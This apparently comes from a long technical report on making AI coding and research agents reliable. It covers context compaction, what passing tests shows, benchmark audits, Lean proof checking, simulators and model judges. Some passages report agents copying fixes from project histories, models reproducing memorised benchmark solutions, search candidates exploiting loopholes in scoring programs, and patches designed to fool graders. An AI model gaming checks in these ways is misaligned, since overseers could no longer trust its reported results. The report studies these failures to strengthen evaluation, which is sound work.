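Interruptions hurt coding less than web research, and the gap was wider when they came later. When the interruption came a quarter of the way through, agents completed 64% of the coding tasks and 53% of the search tasks. At three quarters, they completed 86% of the coding tasks and 35% of the search tasks. A coding agent's edits remain after compaction, while a web research agent's findings may exist only in the conversation. Even without a summary, an agent that received the three-quarters-finished code completed 72% of the tasks, compared with 16% for one that started from the original code with the same number of steps left.

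The test was harsh in some ways. The coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, far too short to need compaction in practice, and the agent got no more steps than the original successful run had used. Some of the drop would have happened even without compaction. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, and it still has a 10% chance of failing the next attempt.

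Compaction can also help, particularly when the context would otherwise be overfull. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that its compaction system raised the success rate of a fairly small model on long SWE-bench runs by 12.3 points. The developers tested their own product on 100 tasks, and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

How a scaffold shortens the history matters too. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared the next actions a model chose when given recent events in full and when given a summary of them. The events had less influence on the model's actions when they were summarised. In an environment where the agent could look things up again, deleting the oldest material worked about as well as summarising when space was moderately limited. These findings favour keeping the latest steps word for word. After summarising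 the history, Gemini CLI asks the model to check whether the summary has lost anything important.

### How the leading agents handle long runs

Files survive compaction, so developers now also have agents keep their plans in files. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends dividing the plan into milestones, each small enough to finish in one loop and each with its own commands for checking the result. If a check fails, the agent must fix the problem before moving on. The file also records decisions, so that the agent doesn't keep switching between two approaches after forgetting why it chose one. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* reports that Codex, using a similar plan, has worked for more than seven hours from a single prompt.

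Newer features change when the agent stops. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a loop that keeps the agent working until there is evidence that it has met the user's goal. The loop suits tasks where the goal is clear but the steps are uncertain, such as making a program faster, and the user should state a goal that can be checked. Claude Code gained a similar feature in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026*.

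Such a rule makes it harder for an agent to stop too early, but a badly chosen condition can keep it working on the wrong thing for hours. The software can also fail. In July 2026, the developer's guide *Goal Mode* (2026) warned that Codex could lose track of its goal after compaction, because the scaffold sometimes dropped the reminder, and that a fast model could exceed its budget before the scaffold told it to finish.

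Reports of how well very long runs work are mostly anecdotes. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story, a research leader at Cognition calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight in the company's coding agent, Devin. *Astra for Coding* (Ronacher, 2026) reports a much worse result with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ronacher, a software developer, asked it for a version of Python with two new language features, and let it organise the work, keep its own notes and hand out tasks to other agents. It ran for 35 hours, used about four billion tokens and wrote a lot of code, but he concluded that it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value".

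## What passing the tests shows

A coding agent that works unsupervised usually stops once the tests pass. How much to trust the result depends on both the tests and how often the agent writes correct patches in the first place.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are correct, and the test suite passes 95% of the correct patches (a false reject rate of 5%) and 15% of the wrong ones (a false accept rate of 15%). Out of 1,000 patches, 285 of the 300 correct ones and 105 of the 700 wrong ones pass. A patch that passes therefore has a 285/390, or 73%, chance of being correct.

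On harder tasks, perhaps only 5% of the agent's patches are correct. Out of every 1,000 patches, about 48 correct ones and 143 wrong ones would then pass the same tests, so only about 25% of the passing patches would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of patches that are correct, a the share of correct patches that pass and f the share of wrong patches that pass, then

P(correct | pass) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

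(With no false rejects, this is the earlier formula for a check after each step, written for right answers instead of wrong ones.)

False accepts affect the answer far more than false rejects do. In the first example, eliminating the false rejects would raise the 73% only to 74%, while halving the false accepts would raise it to 84%. Even an ordinary bug can lead to a false accept. If the tests for the username bug covered only one of the two faulty checks, a patch that fixed only that check would pass.

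### Retrying until the tests pass

Running tests takes little time and compute, so an agent can keep writing patches until one passes. If the attempts are independent, retrying doesn't change the probability that the accepted patch is correct. Each attempt produces a correct patch that passes, an incorrect patch that passes, or a patch that fails, and after a failure the next attempt has the same odds.

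Let s be the chance that any one attempt passes, which is the bottom line of the formula above. The probability that the agent has submitted a correct patch within N attempts is

P(correct | pass) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

In the 5% example, s is 0.19. After ten attempts, there is a 22% chance that the agent has submitted a correct patch, a 66% chance that it has submitted a wrong one, and a 12% chance that it has nothing to submit. The chance that at least one of ten patches is correct (pass@10) is 40%, but the agent often stops at a wrong patch before it reaches a correct one. Its chance of submitting a correct patch cannot exceed 25%, however many attempts it makes.

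Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally "Inference Scaling fLaws"), used this argument against the hope that weak models could match strong ones by trying many times. They tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises that each have an extended version with many more tests. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct.

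The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted solutions turned out to be wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. One wrong solution was accepted for an exercise that asked for the positive numbers in a list. It turned decimals into whole numbers, but the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another solution failed on an empty list.

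Retrying looks even worse when some tasks are harder than others. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy for Llama (87% of its attempts are correct), 42% are hard (13% are correct), and the tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions. A failed first attempt therefore means the task is probably hard. A solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for one that first passes on the second attempt and 42% for one that first passes on the third.

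When to stop therefore depends on how much harm a wrong patch does compared with the good a correct one does. If the two are equal, the agent in this model should give up after two attempts. If the harm is ten times the good, it shouldn't try at all. With real samples from four AI models, and a wrong solution counted as four times as harmful as a correct one was valuable, the best limit was five attempts or fewer, even though extra attempts carried no penalty.

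Those models and exercises are old, but the limit follows from arithmetic and applies to any model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the exact formula above and repeats the HumanEval analysis on 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o.

This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two papers measure different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *accepted* solutions that were wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* solutions that the tests accepted. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to catch. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its mistakes. The strong model's accepted solutions are still correct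 more often, 97% of the time compared with 88%. But a false accept rate measured on an older model probably understates the rate for a newer one, so engineers should measure it again whenever they change models.

False rejects mainly lead to extra attempts, but they lower the success rate when the agent gets only one attempt. In Iyengar's data from an agent on SWE-bench Verified, another model judged each patch, and discarding the patches it rejected cut the success rate of a single run from 32.5% to 25.1%.

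There are two ways around the limit. The first is to make each attempt depend on earlier ones. An agent that reads the error message may write a better patch next time, which raises p, but it may also write one that only satisfies those particular tests, which raises f. The second is to collect several passing patches and choose among them by some other means, as Agentless does with its majority vote. This adds a second check, which helps only as far as it can tell correct patches from wrong ones.

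### What maintainers said about passing patches

Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, want more from a patch than passing tests. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. A maintainer either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

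Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their own project made years ago. To measure this, METR included 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided every model's result by that baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between the scores was 35 points.

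METR sorted the rejections into three main groups: patches that did not fix the reported problem, patches that broke other code, and patches that worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more passing patches that did not fix the problem. More of Claude Opus 4's patches had no fault except poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

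The 24-point gap is not a false accept rate, because tests don't try to judge style and a badly written patch can still be correct. The gap also doesn't come only from maintainers being fussy about details, because METR got a similar result when it counted any patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The gap has a large effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks was about 50 minutes according to the tests, but about 8 minutes according to the maintainers' decisions. Both figures are rough because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length. The maintainers' scores also seemed to be rising more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers that evidence weak, and it largely disappears when you compare only the best model at each date.

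Several features of the study probably made the agents look worse than they would in normal use. Each agent submitted one patch and could not revise it, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the agents could not write mergeable code. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. However, METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

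The sample was small and used a single scaffold. The gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. All five models are now more than a year old, so the gap for current models could be quite different.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, looked for the opposite error. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI divided the 59.4% with serious flaws into three groups:

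| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The developers fixed three problems at once, the task describes one, and the tests check all three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

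In the first example, from a code checker called Pylint, an agent could do everything the report asks and still fail because it chose a different name for its function.

The flawed tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The 59.4% rate does not apply to those, though, because a task with a faulty test is much more likely to be one that a model keeps failing.

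The memorised fixes come from contamination, which means that models saw benchmark tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

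OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

Narrow tests make contamination matter more. If a test accepts only one function name, a model that has memorised the name passes and an equally good model that hasn't memorised it fails. That advantage disappears on a company's private code, which the model has never seen. OpenAI gives examples of memorised tasks but doesn't estimate how many points memorisation adds to a score.

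The two studies examined different errors on different tasks. METR mainly reviewed patches that had passed the tests, on tasks from three projects, while OpenAI reviewed tasks that a model often failed. METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks where false rejects were likely to be common, and METR's 31 patches weren't a random sample either. The two results can't be combined to calculate a corrected score.

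### SWE-bench Pro and what came after it

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The benchmark's designers had tried to avoid the earlier problems. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Public Dataset)*, they used public code whose licences discourage companies from training on it, had people check that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results, and listed each task's requirements so that agents would not have to guess them.

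*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post that appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, carried out with Claude's help. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. In another task, a correct patch would fail because the tests required the true statement "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be evaluated as false.

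In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion about the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by reading the code and running the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

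Many of the faults were narrow or wide tests, but some tests checked too little and some task descriptions pointed to the wrong behaviour. The human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. So the agents may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out than at noticing when it demands something unfair.

By then the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Weak tests would allow some of those passes, and memorised solutions may explain others. Models can also find solutions during a run. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after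 it found some models copying fixes from the projects' histories.

Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, published error rates for both benchmarks. It drew 30 tasks from each, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. The error rates in the table come from VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, and the last two columns show the results of applying the formula to them.

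| Tests | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Correct given a pass, if 30% of patches are correct | Correct given a pass, if 5% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 15% | 5% | 73% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | 79% | 32% |
| DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 99% | 95% |

Datacurve has an interest in the result, 30 tasks is a small sample, and the judging model can also be wrong. Still, the difference is large, and DeepSWE's design makes it plausible. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, people wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never contributed them to the public projects, so there is no published fix to memorise. Each task also has its own purpose-written test, which checks what the program does rather than how the code is written. Most tests in the older benchmarks came from developers who were checking their own change and had no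 reason to allow for a different solution.

Developers have partly moved to these newer benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, according to Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises how companies report such scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave a SWE-bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation. It also reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark without describing the tasks or how it vetted them. Anthropic and Cursor have also published scores on internal benchmarks, and outsiders can't check any of these scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes what reviewers removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on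 any cleaner subset. OpenAI's audits don't meet this standard because the company published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task.

### How to strengthen a test suite

Hidden tests, like those in SWE-bench, make it harder for an agent to write a patch that fits only the tests. This matters even more when developers use the tests as a training reward. But hiding a weak test does not make it more thorough. The original HumanEval tests missed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong solutions, and only the much larger extended suite caught them.

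A second suite can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example, 5% of patches are correct. If an independent second suite has the same error rates and a patch must pass both, the share of wrong patches accepted falls from 15% to about 2%, and a passing patch is correct 68% of the time instead of 25%. However, 10% of correct patches now fail. If the second suite makes the same mistakes as the first, a passing patch is still correct only 25% of the time.

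**Generated tests** are easy to produce, but a model that misunderstood the task will write tests with the same misunderstanding. They can also reject correct work, as many of the tests that Agentless wrote did. *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates checks written by models, found that between 88% and 96% of each model's false rejects came from checks that rejected every example, right or wrong. Engineers can catch such checks by running each new one on a solution they know is correct, if they have one.

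**Mutation testing** measures how well a test suite finds faults. A tool makes many small changes to correct code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the tests on each altered version. If the tests still pass, they may be missing something. For the username bug, one could change `\Z` back to `$` in one of the two patterns in the finished repair. If no test fails, the suite would also have accepted a patch that repaired only the other pattern. Some changes don't affect what the code does, so a person may have to check the ones that no test catches.

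Benchmark designers now apply the same idea to whole patches. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 tasks whose graders must give full marks to a reference solution and zero to the untouched code and to a change that does nothing. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly classify alternative solutions, lazy ones and ones designed to fool it. The alternative solutions reveal false rejects, and the lazy and deceptive ones reveal false accepts.

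**Property-based testing** checks a general rule against many automatically generated inputs, instead of relying on individual examples. Here the rule could be that Django must reject any username containing a character outside the permitted set. The developer doesn't have to think of testing a line break, as long as the generator sometimes produces one in the right place. If one input in 1,000 reveals the fault, 1,000 random inputs will miss it 37% of the time, and 5,000 will miss it less than 1% of the time. This method would probably have caught the solution that mishandled decimals and the one that failed on an empty list. It depends on someone stating the rule correctly, which is easy for usernames and much harder for the layout of a web page.

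Review can cover what is hard to express as a test. For FrontierCode, maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and defined what would make a patch mergeable in their own project. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false accept rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, by the company's own measurement. The grading combines tests with a weighted list of criteria, some of which are blockers. In version 1.1, a patch that fails any blocker scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. A run also scores zero if the agent looked up the solution online.

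Reviewers also make mistakes. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so one reviewer's rejection is weak evidence that a patch is wrong. Written criteria should make reviewers more consistent, but someone has to check the criteria as well as the tests.

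## Proof checkers, simulators and model judges

Agents that plan deliveries, prove theorems or write reports need checks other than software tests, but the loop is the same. The model generates a candidate, a checker examines it, and the scaffold sends any fault back to the model, which tries again until a candidate passes or the attempts run out.

### Generate, check, revise

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues gave an early general description of this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that language models are good at suggesting plans but poor at verifying them, so other programs should check the plans. In their framework, the model drafts a plan and several critics examine it. One critic might check that each action is possible when its turn comes, and another that the plan stays within a budget. The scaffold collects the critics'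 objections into a new prompt.

One of their examples was Blocks World, in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. If a plan lifts block A while block B is still on top of it, the checker reports which step failed and why, and the model can move B first. With this feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of the problems within 15 rounds, compared with about a third in a single attempt.

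The loop helped much less when the researchers disguised the problems by giving the actions unrelated names. GPT-4 then solved only about 10% of them, because it rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. A perfect checker eliminates false accepts, but the model still has to generate a correct answer.

Later in 2024, the same group reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones without a checker. A checker is still needed to guarantee that a particular plan works.

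### When a model checks its own work

A model that checks its own reasoning can make its answers worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without any new information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Some earlier researchers had reported gains, but they stopped the revisions as soon as an answer matched the reference answer, which an agent in real use doesn't have.

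As with debate, a model that is usually right gains little from this kind of review. At 95.5% accuracy, a review that corrects half of the mistakes still lowers overall accuracy if it changes more than about 2.4% of the right answers to wrong ones.

Reasoning models are much better at correcting their own work. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop in which one call writes a proof, another lists its errors as a strict examiner would, and a third revises it. With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Picking the best of 32 separate solutions had given the same models scores of only 21% to 38%. Six problems is a small sample, but the 2023 conclusion no longer holds for every task.

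Outside information still seems to help the best models. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra rejected two of the problems as impossible, and with web access it solved both. (The researchers ran each set-up only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.)

### What a proof checker guarantees

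A proof checker is the strongest automatic check available. In Lean, the most widely used one in this work, a person or a model writes both a statement and its proof as code. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that a large part of the software translates this code into very basic logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Fluent writing has no effect on the kernel. The kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

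A proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary tests try only some of them. But the proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not match the intended requirement.

To prove the repair of the username bug correct, a programmer might specify that every name the check accepts contains only permitted characters. But a check that accepts no names would satisfy this specification, so the specification also has to require that the check accept every name made of permitted characters, up to the length limit.

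A mistake in the formal description of Python's pattern matching, which the proof needs, would be harder to spot. If whoever writes the description believes, as most programmers do, that `$` matches only at the very end of a text, Lean will accept a proof that the original, faulty check is correct.

The proof also doesn't cover the software that runs the program. An AI system wrote a compression library in Lean, with a machine-checked theorem that decompressing a compressed file (below a size limit) gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how Claude then attacked the library for about 19 hours with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. Claude found four inputs that caused crashes, and a memory bug in the Lean runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. These findings don't contradict the theorem, which covers neither the runtime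 nor damaged files that the library did not produce.

### Two machine-checked proofs from 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read.

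Earlier that month the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean". The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, answered all four within a day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their statement.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it |
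| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement and found no difference |
| Could it be exploiting a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers in different languages accepted it, and two of those come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof |

The statement fits on one line and Alpöge did not write it, so people had to judge one line instead of 17 million. The third question matters because someone can get code to compile by changing the theorem or assuming something extra. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) describes a proposal for standard files that would reveal either change. The Riemann proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

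OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof about the equations that describe the motion of fluids, in both a written paper and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they do not match. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it a weaker result, and its proof uses a different series.

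The mismatch doesn't affect the main theorem, which Lean has checked. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution different from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But Lean's check doesn't cover the paper's sharper m + 4 bound, so a mathematician who wants to use it would have to check that argument by hand.

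Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Someone who knew only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

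Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case. This worst-case result does not measure how often translations go wrong in practice.

Most written mathematics has no formal version. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he worries most about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean.

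### Simulators and scoring programs

Many goals have no proof of success. Nobody can prove that a delivery schedule is the best one, but a program can estimate how long the deliveries would take. Such a score also guides a search, because a candidate that beats the previous one is progress even if still far from the goal.

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. A user supplies a starting program and a scoring program. Gemini models propose edits, the scaffold runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps the promising ones as examples for later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a method, which a program can check exactly, for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs.

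AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. A simulator scored the rule using records of past workloads, so a good score was only a prediction. Google then deployed the rule and reported that its measurements agreed with the simulator. The gain was about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity.

A search that tries thousands of candidates will also find the scoring program's mistakes. For example, if a curve must stay above zero everywhere but the program checks it at only 100 points, a candidate that dips below zero between two of those points can get the top score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran into such loopholes when they used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and had to make their scoring programs stricter.

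Simulators can also check an action before an agent takes it. Nowaczyk gives the example of an agent that looks after a fleet of electric vehicles. When one of them overheats, the agent suspects that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells, and runs a simulation of that vehicle. If the predicted risk is too high, a supervising program authorises a reversible limit on the vehicle's power and alerts an operator. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, the agent does nothing except call a person. The simulation catches a bad plan only if the simulator includes whatever would make the plan fail. If the real cause is a corroded connector and the simulator doesn't model connectors, the prediction may look fine.

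### Reference answers

A numerical reference answer makes checking simple, since a program only has to compare two numbers. Chandra and colleagues designed their physics problems to be checked this way. Experts supplied the problems and answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The same formula can be written in many ways, so the researchers assigned values to the symbols and asked for a number. They considered having a language model compare the formulas but decided this would add another source of error.

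GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 questions right when it could search the web. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers differed from the experts'. When the researchers took these cases back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra had been right in every case. A later check found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, so the answer key had to allow for more than one choice of convention.

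As models improve, more of their disagreements with the reference answers will come from errors in the reference answers. Suppose 6% of the reference answers are wrong. If a weak model is wrong 40% of the time, a disagreement is usually the model's error. With a stronger model that is wrong only 2% of the time, about three-quarters of the disagreements come from errors in the reference answers. A perfect model would score 94%, and all of its apparent mistakes would be reference errors. It therefore makes sense to re-examine disagreements with a strong model before counting them as failures.

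Numerical agreement can also mislead, because a model can reach the right number by a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, makes this point, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a right answer from invalid reasoning as a failure. That standard may be too strict for an engineer who needs one number, but not for a physicist who wants to extend the derivation. Bad reasoning that worked once is also less likely to work on the next problem.

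### Language models as judges

Most reports, designs and customer emails cannot be checked with a proof, simulator or reference answer. The scaffold can instead use a language model to judge them, either by scoring one output against written criteria or by choosing the better of two.

"Does the reply state the refund amount, and does it match the order record?" gives a model judge two facts to check, whereas "Is this a good reply?" leaves it to choose the standard. Asking for evidence also helps, because a person can then check the verdict. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the Navier–Stokes lemma with its Lean version. In under four minutes it identified the extra derivative and gave the file and line numbers. Because they had named the lemma and said they suspected a mistranslation, this does not show how often the model would find such a mismatch unaided, or how often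 it would report one that isn't there.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test of model judges. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between chatbot answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. Some judges also favoured longer answers, and some showed signs of favouring their own. Running each comparison in both orders, and counting a win only if both verdicts agree, removes much of the order effect but doesn't correct a preference for length.

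Model judges agree with people less often on professional work. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks such as legal briefs and engineering designs from 44 occupations, and had experienced professionals compare the models' work with a human expert's. An automatic judge agreed with the professionals about 66% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time. The judge was nearly as good as a second expert by this measure, but the measure is weak because the experts often disagreed with each other.

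**Calibration** means comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted labels and correcting for its errors. As in the formula for tests, let a be the share of right answers that the judge passes and f the share of wrong ones. If the judge passes a share q of all answers, the true share of right answers is

p = (q − f) / (a − f)

Suppose experts label a sample and find that the judge passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If it passes 62% of a new batch, the true success rate is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. This estimate is sensitive to f, the share of wrong answers the judge passes. If the sample contained 50 wrong answers, f could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%, which puts the true rate between roughly 53% and 65%. As with tests, f may be higher for a newer model. If f rises to 40%, the same 62% pass rate would mean a success rate of 44%.

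A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its answers wrong and a judge misses one error in ten. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, the wrong answers that get through make up 1% of all answers. If half of the agent's errors come from a misconception that the judge shares, and the judge misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, that figure rises to 5.5%.

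Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. A judge from a different company may help, but as with voting, different models can still share errors.

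### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

If checks contribute so much to reliability, agents should do best where good checks exist. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It adds that most benchmarks use automatic checks, which also make the tasks suitable for training, so published scores may reflect the kind of work that is improving fastest.

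Their own evidence is an experiment in which frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chandra and colleagues offer some support from physics. They found that calculation was nearly perfect, but noted that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a related question when the first is too hard, though they say they can't quantify these impressions.

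All of this is good evidence that a gap exists, but much weaker evidence that it is growing. One round of rejected papers can't show growth, because researchers would have to measure both kinds of task repeatedly by the same standards.

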